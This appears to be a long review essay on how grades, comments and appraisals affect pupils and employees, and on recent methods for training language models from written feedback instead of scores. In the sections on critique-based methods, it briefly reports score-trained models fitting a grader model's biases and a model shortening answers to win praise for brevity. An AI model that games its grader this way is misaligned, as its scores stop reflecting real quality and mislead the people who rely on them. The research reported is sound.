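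Grading by rank probably makes things worse. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Norm- and Criterion-Referenced Grading Systems on Students’ Course-Related Expectations*, 547 current and recent college students imagined taking a course. Those who imagined being graded by rank expected to care more about their performance relative to others, and less about mastering the material, than those who imagined being graded against a fixed standard. A meta-analysis of 79 studies, *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, found that negative feedback seems to be less discouraging when it is based on an objective standard, and when it includes details on how to improve.

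I would guess from these studies that fixed-standard grades have a weaker version of the same effect, but none of the studies repeats Butler's comparison using such grades and checks which suggestions pupils follow.

### Grades and comments in ordinary schoolwork

An older study seems to point the other way. Kappan's *Are comments on student work superior to grades?* describes how the psychologist Ellis Page had 74 secondary school teachers mark a test in 1958. Some pupils got only a score and a letter grade, some also got a stock remark such as "Let's raise this grade!", and some got an individual comment with their grade. On the next test, pupils with stock remarks did better than those with only grades, and pupils with individual comments did better still. If this is right, a comment can help even when it appears beside a grade.

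But the result has not replicated well. According to Krampen (1987), a 1976 paper by Stewart and White looked at 12 attempts to replicate Page's study and found little agreement with its main finding. The article cites that same paper as confirming the result.

A later experiment with college students is closer to Butler's result. *Effects of Temporary Mark Withholding on Academic Performance* (Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner, 2021) describes how Lipnevich and Smith had students revise a 500-word essay. The essays improved more when students hadn't seen a grade, and they improved most when students received an instructor's comments and no grade. But when the feedback included praise, seeing a grade made no difference, which suggests that grades don't always make comments less effective.

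*A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence, combining studies of elementary and secondary school pupils. Pupils who got grades had lower achievement and less healthy motivation than pupils who got comments. Compared with pupils who got no feedback, they had higher achievement but lower motivation. So grades seem to help pupils learn, but less than comments do.

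The meta-analysis is less informative about grades and comments together. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2025), in *Impact of Displaying Grades Vs. Not Displaying Grades on Academic Performance*, report no significant difference in performance between pupils who got both and pupils who got only grades, as one would expect if grades cancel the benefit of comments. But they found few studies that compared pupils who got both with pupils who got only comments, the most relevant comparison here.

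In an earlier experiment of her own, *Grade Expectations*, Koenka (2015) found more favourable results for giving grades and comments together. She studied 161 girls in 13 maths and science classes at one school. She randomly assigned each class to receive grades, comments, both or no feedback on a test, and told the girls that the test would count towards their course grade. She measured their motivation at the start, again when they knew what feedback to expect, and again after they had received it.

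Girls who received both a grade and a comment became more interested in the subject for its own sake and more focused on mastering it. Girls who received only comments became more interested too, but they also became keener to outperform others, which is not what Butler's account predicts. However, only the girls who received both became less confident that they could do well.

This is good evidence against the view that a grade always spoils a pupil's motivation. It isn't direct evidence about whether the girls used the comments, because the results concern motivation, not later work. The school was also unusual, a competitive private school in a large Canadian city, according to Ohio State's *Study wins prestigious award for EHE postdoctoral researcher*. In the same article, Koenka speculates that the girls who received both a grade and comments may have felt swamped by so much feedback,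 and suggests that teachers could give the comments before the grade.

### Comments first, marks later

Universities have tried this, partly because many students never open their comments. Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner describe a study by Mensink and King of 1,462 pieces of coursework. Students opened the comments 58% of the time when they could see the mark without doing so, and 83% of the time when the mark was in the same file. But a student who opens the file to find the mark may not read the comments.

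Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner tested a three-day delay in two experiments with psychology students. In the first, they randomly assigned 116 second-year students to see either the comments or the mark on a lab report first. On a similar report the next semester, students who had seen the comments first improved by 2.5 points out of 20, and the others by 0.7.

The group that saw the comments first had scored 1.3 points lower on the first report, before anyone received feedback. In both groups, students who started lower tended to improve more. The comments-first group scored only 0.4 points higher on the second report, so much of its larger improvement may have come from its lower start.

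The second experiment compared 97 third-year students who got their comments three days before their marks with 90 students from the previous year who got both at once. Of the students with the delay, 95% opened their comments, compared with 78% of those without it. Students with the delay improved by 1.4 points out of 23 from one report to the next, while those without it improved by 0.1.

Part of the improvement could be due to more generous marking, because different teams of lecturers marked the two reports in each year. The rise in opened comments accounted for only about 7% of the effect on marks, a share that was not statistically significant. Opening a comment is a crude measure of using it, as the researchers say, but the experiment still doesn't show that the delay worked by getting students to use their comments.

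Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias kept the comments and varied only whether pupils saw their grades. They followed 99 pupils in four history classes at a school in Madrid. The teachers graded every piece of work out of 10, and the pupils knew this. Two classes saw their grades on the first two pieces but not on the last two, and the other two did the reverse. Before each piece, the teacher told the class whether they would see the grade.

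| Classes | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades shown, then hidden | 5.89 (shown) | 5.81 (shown) | 6.80 (hidden) | 6.73 (hidden) |
| Grades hidden, then shown | 6.37 (hidden) | 5.83 (hidden) | 5.40 (shown) | 6.86 (shown) |

The two groups differed significantly only on the third piece, just after the switch. The researchers conclude that seeing grades hurts performance at first, but that pupils soon adapt.

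The timing suggests that expecting to see a grade affects how pupils approach the work. Pupils did the third piece before they could see a grade for it. The classes that did well on it had most recently received comments with grades, while the classes that did badly had most recently received comments alone. If a grade stopped pupils from using the comment beside it, the opposite should have happened. On the fourth piece, pupils who had just received a grade with their comments did about as well as those who had received only comments, so that piece doesn't show grades crowding out comments either.

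The experiment had only four classes and used a different task each time, so its result is far from conclusive. The comments were also mostly brief corrections and praise, which gave pupils little to use in their next piece of work. Even if pupils commonly ignored comments, that would have been hard to detect here.

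## Employees whose appraisal sets their pay and their development

Many employers use the same appraisal to decide raises and promotions and to help employees improve. A low rating can therefore have more serious consequences than a low grade on Butler's puzzles, which hurt only a child's pride. This gives employees a good reason to dispute criticism, and managers a reason to soften it or give a higher rating.

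### Criticism and pay at General Electric

Meyer, Kay and French wrote in *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal* (1965) that managers had argued about appraisal for years, but hardly anyone had tested it scientifically. They followed 92 employees at a General Electric plant through two meetings with their managers. The first covered past performance and salary. The second, about two weeks later, set goals for improvement, and the researchers varied how much say the employee had in choosing those goals.

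In the first meeting, managers made an average of 13 criticisms, and employees reacted defensively to about seven of them, for instance by denying the fault or blaming someone else. Constructive responses were rare. Before the meeting, the average employee had rated their own performance at the 77th percentile, so even a fair rating was likely to disappoint them.

Employees who had received more criticism than average made less progress on their goals over the next 10 to 12 weeks. Praise seemed to make little difference. Meyer and colleagues concluded that a manager can't act as a judge justifying a salary decision and as a counsellor helping someone improve in the same conversation. They proposed separate meetings for the two roles.

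The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers didn't control how much managers criticized each employee, and employees with more faults may have been slower to improve anyway, though they found little sign of that. Everyone also had a salary meeting followed by a goals meeting, so the study can't show whether employees would have been less defensive about the same 13 criticisms with no salary decision attached.

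The company also tried a new system in which managers talked with employees often about goals, gave no summary ratings and discussed salary separately. Employees under this system had better attitudes to appraisal and were more likely to have taken steps to improve than those under the old one. But the new system changed several things at once, and any of them could have caused these differences.

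The main General Electric study had no group without appraisals, so Gallup went too far when it later cited the research as showing that performance appraisals don't work. *Bringing New Ideas to Light*, a 2017 history of General Electric's personnel research, more modestly claims that Meyer's work foreshadowed the later literature on coaching.

### A test of the split itself

In a study published in 2002, Boswell and Boudreau examined a group of employees whose employer had separated the developmental and evaluative uses of appraisal, with different people handling each use at different times. They compared this group's attitudes and intentions with those of a control group that had no such change.

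The separation had no effect on attitudes, but it did affect intentions. Contrary to the split-roles theory, employees in the separated group said they were less likely to use development in the future.

One possible reason is that the link to pay had given employees a motive to develop. An employee may sign up for a course partly because the manager who sets the rating will notice. If somebody else handles development, that motive weakens. Another possible reason is that employees took the split as a sign that development mattered less to the company. The study's main results don't distinguish between these explanations.

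A null result can't rule out a small benefit, and what people say they will do is an imperfect guide to what they do. Studies with this kind of control group also often compare existing groups of employees, who may differ in other ways. But the original claim deserves at least as much doubt, because it rests on a study that never varied whether the roles were separated. Boswell and Boudreau's evidence is more relevant to the narrow question of whether separating the roles makes employees more receptive.

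Neither study shows whether employees ignored the content of the feedback, as Butler's memory test suggested that many children had. *Administrative and Developmental Functions in Performance Appraisals* (Stephan and Dorfman, 1989) reports an experiment that did measure performance after each kind of feedback. Feedback in an administrative format improved accuracy but not speed, while feedback in a developmental format improved speed but not accuracy. People who received the developmental format also did better on a second task, which suggests that they were more motivated in general. Which format an employer preferred would therefore depend on whether it counted only errors or only output.

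### The manager changes the rating

A manager can adjust a rating to suit its purpose, but a reward model gives an output the same score whether developers use that score to train a policy or only to monitor one.

*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies that varied the stated purpose of a rating and covered 57,775 people. Ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion, were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or employee development. Three studies supplied 92% of the people, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight.

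The gap was much larger in realistic conditions:

| Comparison | Larger gap | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Field, 0.41 | Laboratory, 0.09 |
| Who gave the ratings | People in organizations, 0.50 | Students, 0.22 |
| Direction | Superior rates subordinate, 0.40 | Subordinate rates superior, 0.09 |

These figures compare ratings used for pay with a group that included both developmental ratings and confidential ratings that managers gave only for research, so they don't isolate the difference between pay and development. A manager may be franker in a confidential form than in a rating that an employee will read, even if the employee's pay doesn't depend on it. Gorman's *Debunking the Myths of Performance Appraisal/Management* cites the one-third figure as if it reflected only the difference between pay and development.

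The figure of a third also includes a statistical correction. The average gap that the studies observed was 0.25 standard deviations. Jawahar and Williams assumed that the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, which gives

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.60}} \approx 0.32$$

The larger number estimates the gap for ratings with no random error. A quarter of a standard deviation is the better estimate for the ratings people actually receive.

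Suppose honest ratings follow a normal distribution, and linking them to pay adds a quarter of a standard deviation to each one. The order stays the same, so the company can still promote its best people. But an exactly average employee now gets a rating higher than about 60% of the honest ones. If the company offers extra help to anyone who scores more than one standard deviation below the honest average, 16 in every 100 employees should qualify, but only about 11 will. For raters in organizations, the observed gap was 0.39 standard deviations, which would reduce the number who qualify to about eight.

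A uniform rise like this wouldn't affect a language model trained by policy gradient with the usual baseline, because subtracting the average score removes it. An employee who sees only one rating can't subtract the average, so inflated ratings can still be useful for ranking employees while giving each of them too favorable a view of their own work.

Managers are unlikely to inflate every rating equally, though. Suppose five employees deserve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a manager who dreads unpleasant conversations gives them 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The average rises from 3 to 3.8, and the variance falls from 2 to 0.56. Both evaluation and guidance suffer, because the company can no longer tell the two weakest employees apart, and the weakest is told that their work is in the middle of the scale. Jawahar and Williams expect administrative ratings to bunch together in this way, but they compared average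 ratings and didn't measure the spread.

How much managers inflate ratings can also depend on things unrelated to the work. In a dissertation, Padgett (1988) found that the difference between raters' public and private ratings depended on how free they felt to be honest and how they expected the person they were rating to react. An employee who argues could therefore get a better rating than an equally good one who doesn't. Managers also sometimes mark down a rebellious subordinate who has performed well.

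Jawahar and Williams estimated that the true effect could plausibly range from −0.46 to 1.11 across settings, so a link to pay may lower ratings in some places. A company therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a third of a standard deviation from everyone's rating.

Inflated ratings can still carry information. Cappelli and Conyon (2016), in *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?*, studied one American firm from 2001 to 2007 and found that scores varied considerably between employees, and for the same employee over time. The scores were also related to merit pay, bonuses, promotions, dismissals and quits, which shows that the ratings had consequences at that firm. This is weaker evidence that the ratings were accurate, since bonuses based on ratings will correlate with them even if the ratings are poor.

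Jawahar and Williams recommend that researchers who need an honest measure collect new ratings solely for research. Such a rating works like a held-out evaluator. They warn that collecting candid ratings "for research" and then using them to set pay would work once at best and might well be dishonest. After that, managers would know that the ratings were used to set pay.

These results give a reason to separate the two uses even if employees feel no better about it. A developmental rating that can't affect pay may be more candid, and so more useful as guidance. But this works only if the manager believes the rating won't reach whoever decides on pay.

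### When the separation is only on paper

Fifteen years after the original research, General Electric commissioned another large study of its appraisals. *An Appraisal of Performance Appraisal* (Resnick and Mohrman, 1981) reports on more than 2,000 questionnaires from managers and subordinates at nine sites. Only one site tied appraisal directly to salary, but people at all nine linked the two indirectly, and six sites appraised employees and decided their salaries at the same time.

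Managers and subordinates agreed that salary got less attention in the appraisal meeting than any other topic they were asked about. But when asked how far the evaluation had been based on a salary decision already made, subordinates averaged 3.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.0 for managers. Some subordinates apparently suspected that the manager had decided the raise first and then written an appraisal to match.

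About 87% of subordinates wanted at least some discussion of pay decisions during the appraisal. When asked what they liked least about appraisal, 52% of subordinates said it wasn't tied to salary, which was their most common complaint. Among managers, 26% gave the same answer.

Talking about pay can also make the feedback more informative. Resnick and Mohrman, drawing on research by Prince and Lawler, tentatively suggest that a manager who has to explain a raise gives more specific reasons, which the employee can then question. The size of the raise also shows which parts of the job the company values. A manager might praise someone's teamwork every year but give the biggest raises to whoever sells the most, and an employee who never hears how pay relates to performance could spend years improving at the wrong thing.

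Managers and subordinates also disagreed about whether the meetings had helped. While 76% of managers thought the subordinate had obtained information that would allow specific improvements, only 40% of subordinates agreed. Similarly, 46% of managers said performance had improved since the appraisal, compared with 7% of subordinates. A company that asked only its managers would think its appraisals guided employees far better than the employees thought they did.

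The timing of the final written evaluation may also matter. About nine in ten managers had completed it before the meeting. When managers finished it during or after the meeting, both sides reported that the subordinate had learned more about the job, and subordinates took a larger part in the discussion. Managers who wait may already be better listeners, so the delay itself may not be the cause. But the finding fits the common-sense view that there is little point in discussing an evaluation that can't change.

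Resnick and Mohrman recommend discussing appraisal and salary in separate meetings, while being open about the connection between them. The appraisal meeting would mention pay without dwelling on it, and a later salary meeting would explain how the appraisal and other factors led to the pay decision. Resnick and Mohrman acknowledge that a survey of existing systems can't show what would happen if the company changed those systems.

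This arrangement makes the link explicit but doesn't solve the employee's original problem. An employee who asks for help and admits to struggling with a new system also gives the manager a reason to lower the next rating. Holding the salary meeting a month later doesn't make the manager forget the admission. Using a different person as coach offers more protection, but only if the coach doesn't share what they learn with the person who sets the rating. That person then has to judge the employee without some of the most detailed information anyone in the company has.

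The weight that employers put on each use also varies between countries. Latham and Mann (2006) cite Fletcher and Perry's observation that appraisals in countries such as Canada and the United States often differentiate among employees for pay and promotion, whereas those in many Asian and Latin American countries put relatively more emphasis on development. In *New approaches to dealing with performance management*, Murphy and DeNisi (2023) report that structured appraisals are still the norm around the world, despite claims that organizations are abandoning appraisal. They advise employers to be clearer about what their appraisals are for.

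## Language models trained on written feedback instead of a number

Pupils and employees can ignore a written comment, but in most reinforcement learning the model never receives one. Suppose a coding model's program crashes, and the test system reports that line 73 divided by zero and which input caused it. The trainer discards this message and records only a fail, which it applies equally to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the program. It discards the message even when every attempt fails and the equal scores give the model nothing to learn from.

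Several recent methods use the written feedback itself to train the model. They differ in how the feedback changes the weights and in how much they still depend on a score.

### Predicting the same answer again with the feedback in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). *Distillation* means training one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In SDPO the student and the teacher are essentially the same model, but the teacher has the feedback in its context. The method works as follows:

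1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The test system runs each one and returns any error messages or failed tests.
3. The trainer gives the model the question again, this time with the feedback, and has it go over its old answer. The model writes nothing new. At each position it only computes how likely each possible next token is, now that the feedback is in view.
4. The trainer updates the weights so that the model's predictions without the feedback move closer to its predictions with it.

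The training loss adds up the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The "stopgrad" makes the optimizer treat the teacher's predictions as fixed. Without it, the optimizer could also close the gap by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

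This is still a policy-gradient update, but each candidate token $\hat y_t$ gets its own multiplier:

$$A_t(\hat y_t) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The multiplier is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model answers with `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the "+ 1" should be removed. Given the feedback, the model's predictions change near the "+ 1" and hardly anywhere else. Suppose the probability of the plus sign falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability of a closing bracket there rises from 0.05 to 0.8. Their multipliers are then about −2.2 and +2.8. The feedback doesn't mention `range` or the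 plus sign, so the model has to infer which part of the code it refers to.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO, which learns from scores alone, on 131 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers.

Some of this gain might come from having a separate number for each token. To check, the researchers averaged SDPO's multipliers over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. A single number per answer can therefore guide a model better when the trainer derives it from informative feedback.

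The most informative experiment used nine problems that the model almost never solved. Until the model solved a problem, it could learn only from the error messages. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, while repeated sampling from the untrained model found one in 41.5%. A model with fixed weights that read the feedback on its earlier attempts in its context found one in 35.6%. The sample is small, and the researchers kept only problems that at least one of the methods solved.

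SDPO needs a model that can understand the feedback. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. Mixing the two methods helped another small model but slightly hurt larger ones.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used a related method to train its Composer 2.5 model. The company inserted a short hint where the model could have done better, such as just before a bad tool call. It then trained the model, without the hint, to match the predictions it made with the hint.

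### Learning which answers draw which comments

In SDPO, the feedback helps the model reassess an answer it has already written. A *feedback-conditional policy* instead receives a comment before it writes the answer. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected answers and comments on them, then trained a model to produce each answer when given the question and the comment on that answer. Bad answers are safe to train on because they are paired with unfavourable comments. To get a good answer to a new question, the user puts a favourable comment, such as "Correct and clear", before the question.

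If training works perfectly, the model follows Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

The probability of answer $o$ given comment $c$ depends on how often the original model writes that answer and how often that answer receives that comment. Suppose the original model gives a correct, concise answer 20% of the time, a correct but wordy one 30% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. If 90% of the concise answers, 10% of the wordy ones and none of the wrong ones receive the comment "correct and concise", putting that comment first raises the share of concise answers from 20% to about 86%.

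Training then continues with new answers. The model answers questions that have a favourable comment in front, another model (GPT-5-nano) comments on each answer, and the first model trains on the answer paired with GPT-5-nano's comment. For example, if the comment in front was "concise" but GPT-5-nano calls the answer "wordy", the model trains on it as an example of a wordy answer.

On five mathematics benchmarks, training a feedback-conditional policy on written feedback raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 27.0% to 38.7%. GRPO, which used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%. On other reasoning tasks, the feedback-conditional policy scored 47.8% and the best score-based method scored 47.5%. Written feedback therefore worked about as well as numerical scores, without clearly improving on them.

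The grader, GPT-5-nano, ended up giving GRPO higher scores than the feedback-conditional policy, although the two were about equally accurate. Some of the rise in GRPO's scores apparently came from fitting the grader's biases rather than from better mathematics.

Written comments can create a similar problem. When favourable comments praised brevity, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and shortened its answers further. This made training unstable until the researchers removed comments about length.

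### Turning a corrected attempt into a better first one

A critique can also help a model write a better second attempt, which can then become training data. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that get critiques during training but must answer without them afterwards. Rewarding both attempts in the ordinary way mainly teaches a model to revise, and may barely improve the first attempt, which is the one most users want to be right.

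Their solution is to take the second attempt, which the model wrote after reading the critique, and train the model to produce it directly from the original question:

$$\nabla \ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(y_1) - \bar R_0)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)\,\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original question, $y_1$ is the second attempt, $R(y_1)$ is its reward and $\bar R_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. If one of eight first attempts is right and all eight second attempts are right, each second attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Trainers would usually subtract the average reward of the second attempts instead, which would give each a weight of zero, so the model would learn nothing from its corrections.

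Song and colleagues also tried adding a different task to ordinary training, in which the model predicts the critique of its own answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from Qwen3-235B and then tested its first attempts. Results are percentages, except for the stories, which a judge scored out of 10:

| Task | Score only | Critiques, ordinary training | Training on second attempts | Predicting critiques |
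|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Except on Binary Matrix, critiques did little for first attempts until the researchers changed the training method to make use of them.

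In another comparison, they kept the method for training on second attempts but replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. This lowered accuracy on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Since the reward and the learner stayed the same, the content of the critiques must have made the difference. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so the critiques may have worked partly by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. SDPO's error messages came from running code, so its gains on programming problems can't be explained this way.

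### How much the critique adds to a score

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines critiques with scores in a way that allows an estimate of what each contributes. When all of a model's attempts at a question fail, the model reads a critique of each and tries again. The trainer adds some of the new attempts to the batch and updates the model using ordinary scores. The critique therefore affects the weights only by helping the model find answers that score well.

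The researchers varied what the model read before trying again. These are average accuracies over eight benchmarks:

| What the model read | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best score-only method) | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| That the answer was wrong | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| That it was wrong, and the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| A step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Telling the model only whether its answer was right and letting it try again gave roughly two fifths of the full gain, and the detailed critique accounted for the rest. A second analysis, which added the parts of the method one at a time to Qwen2.5-7B-Base, was less favourable to critiques. Adding critiques and random retries raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from the last step, which gave extra weight to successful retries that the model would otherwise have been unlikely to write.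 These gains depend on the order of the steps, because the weighting needs the retries introduced earlier.

The average also depends heavily on two small tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, about four fifths of the gain over the best score-only method came from the mathematics contests AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, where the difference was about 11 questions in total.

On open-ended tasks such as chat and creative writing, critiques of single answers seem to add very little. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, compared Critique-GRPO, which uses such critiques, with training on the same kind of reward without them. The average score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 40.9 with critiques and 39.9 without, and for Qwen3-8B it was 67.0 in both cases.

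The paper's own method, GOLF, shows the model several failed attempts and their critiques together, and also trains it to revise. It reached 50.2 and 69.3. On three benchmarks it matched the final result of score-only training in less than half as many steps. A model may learn more from a critique when it can also compare its failures, but GOLF changes too many things at once to be sure.

### A teacher that knows too much

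Self-distillation trains a model to predict as if it had information that it won't have when it answers. In the example with `range`, the question never said to leave out n. A model that overgeneralizes from this example may leave out the last number even when users want it.

In mathematics, the problem is that seeing a worked solution can make a model express less doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared a reasoning model's answers with and without a worked solution in its context. The model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 180 times per answer without the solution and about nine times with it. Its answers were also a seventh as long when it had the solution.

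They then trained the model on 800 correct answers written with a solution in view. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55% to 20%, but only to 51% when the correct answers were written without a solution in view. The model trained on answers written with a solution in view had learnt to write like someone who already knows the answer, without the doubts and checks that help it catch mistakes.

SDPO had a similar effect when the teacher saw full solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% relative to its starting level, while GRPO raised it slightly. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw less of the solution. Hübotter and colleagues had counted SDPO's shorter answers as an advantage, since GRPO's often repeated the same reasoning. On their science questions, the shorter answers were usually more accurate too. Removing expressions of doubt seems to do more harm on unfamiliar problems,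 where the model's first idea is more likely to be wrong.

These experiments gave solutions to the teacher, and a solution contains much more information than an error message. The results are evidence of a risk in feedback that reveals the answer, but weaker evidence about feedback that only points out an error.

### Credit in the wrong places

Part of the signal in self-distillation has little to do with the question. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a model's answer to a problem about binary strings, self-distillation rewarded the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" about as much as the choice of algorithm.

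To find such tokens, the researchers keep the answer and feedback but swap in an unrelated question. If the teacher still gives a token a high probability, the token probably isn't specific to the original question. Their method, CREDIT, takes the token's reward and subtracts a tenth of the teacher's log-probability for that token under the unrelated question.

This raised the average across science and tool-use tasks from 66.0 to 67.0 for Qwen3-8B and from 63.8 to 68.2 for OLMo-3-7B. More than half of the OLMo gain came from biology, where the estimates were very uncertain. Subtracting much more than a tenth made results worse.

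Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, identified a deeper problem. An essay's opening can commit the writer to a circular argument three paragraphs later. SDPO would correct the wording of the argument but give the opening no blame for leading there. In full, the gradient of its loss has two parts:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla D_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)\sum_{\tau\ge t} D_\tau\Big]$$

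$D_t$ is the mismatch between student and teacher at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the text so far. The left-hand part, which is the only part SDPO keeps, adjusts the next token, taking the text so far as given. The right-hand part makes a token less likely if it leads to text where student and teacher disagree.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that SDPO can leave a model with a worse policy because its update omits part of the gradient. In their two-step task, the student and teacher disagree only after one of the possible opening moves. SDPO's update never changes the opening move, so the student's expected reward stays at 1/3. With the full gradient, the student learns to open differently and its expected reward rises to 2/5. A student able to match the teacher at every step wouldn't need the missing part of the gradient, because no disagreement would remain.

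They also prove that copying a better teacher can make a student worse, at least at first. Suppose a student gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 5% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 80% of the time and a bad one (0) 15% of the time, for an average reward of 0.45. Its teacher gives the same answers 55%, 1% and 44% of the time, for an average of about 0.56. SDPO's loss pushes the student away from mediocre answers. Under the idealized update in the proof, about 70% of the probability that mediocre answers lose goes at first to bad answers, because the student gives those three times as often as excellent ones, so the average reward falls. If the teacher never changed, the student would eventually match it, but in SDPO the teacher usually changes during training.

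In practice, SDPO's flaws appear to do only modest harm. Agrawal and colleagues developed DistIL, which restores the missing part and uses a different loss. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 48.2% of problems, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. The flaws thus lowered SDPO's score much less than the feedback raised it.

### Where a score remains

All of these methods still use a score or a verdict of right or wrong somewhere in training:

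| Method | What the written feedback does | What a score or verdict still does in training |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Changes the credit for each token | Picks successful attempts to show the teacher |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Tells the model what kind of answer to write | Picks the first training examples and the favourable comments |
| Training on second attempts | Helps the model correct its answer | Weights every update |
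| Critique-GRPO | Helps the model correct failed answers | Triggers retries and weights every update |
| GOLF | Helps the model combine and correct failed answers | Decides which corrections to use and weights every update |

SDPO relies on its own successful attempts as well as on written feedback. In a test that stopped after 60 training steps, accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone, and 48.3% with both. GRPO's 41.2% came from a different run, so the comparison is inexact, but error messages alone clearly don't account for SDPO's lead. On science and tool-use tasks without written feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's teacher had only successful attempts to work from, so this result supports more detailed guidance but doesn't show that written feedback helps.

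Shen and colleagues found a similar dependence in CREDIT. When they removed the correct solution from the teacher's context but kept the model's own reasoning, accuracy rose to 57.1% and then fell to 26.7%.

Luo and colleagues say their method needs no data filtering, but in their experiments they dropped questions that the model always or never got right, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question. They also used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to decide which comments were favourable.

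The final tests also vary in how independent they are of training. Shen and colleagues, who follow SDPO's setup for LiveCodeBench, describe a final test that uses the same 131 problems as training, with half of its checks also supplying the training feedback. This is fair to every method in the comparison but doesn't show how well the models would do on new problems. GPT-4o judged the final answers on GOLF's open-ended tasks, but it had also written the reference answers used for comparison in the training reward. The feedback-conditional policy had a more independent test in mathematics because the researchers measured its accuracy on separate benchmarks instead of relying on GPT-5-nano's judgment.

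## Whether language models act on what a critique says

Feedback can improve a model's work even if the model doesn't use its content, because any feedback gives the model another try and most of it shows that the first try failed. When Song and colleagues replaced critiques with verdicts alone, accuracy fell, so the content mattered in that case. Other experiments test this more closely by changing only the wording of the critique, or by making the feedback so good that a model should act on it.

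### Changing only the critique

In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train a small student model on problems it has already attempted. A stronger teacher model critiques each attempt and writes a corrected answer. The student then learns to produce that answer from the problem, its own attempt and the critique. In the final test, it is given only the problem.

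To find out whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers built three training sets from about 10,000 problems, with the same attempts and the same corrected answers in each. One set kept the original critiques. Another used real critiques of unrelated problems. The last used one generic sentence throughout: "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." These are the average accuracies over three training runs:

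| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the student's own error | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| About an unrelated problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |
| Generic sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |

Relevant critiques did best on the three harder tests. On GSM8K the critiques made no difference. The researchers think this test was too easy to show a difference, since the model had scored 85.3% before training. But that score leaves some room for improvement, so this kind of training may not help with the problems the model still gets wrong there.

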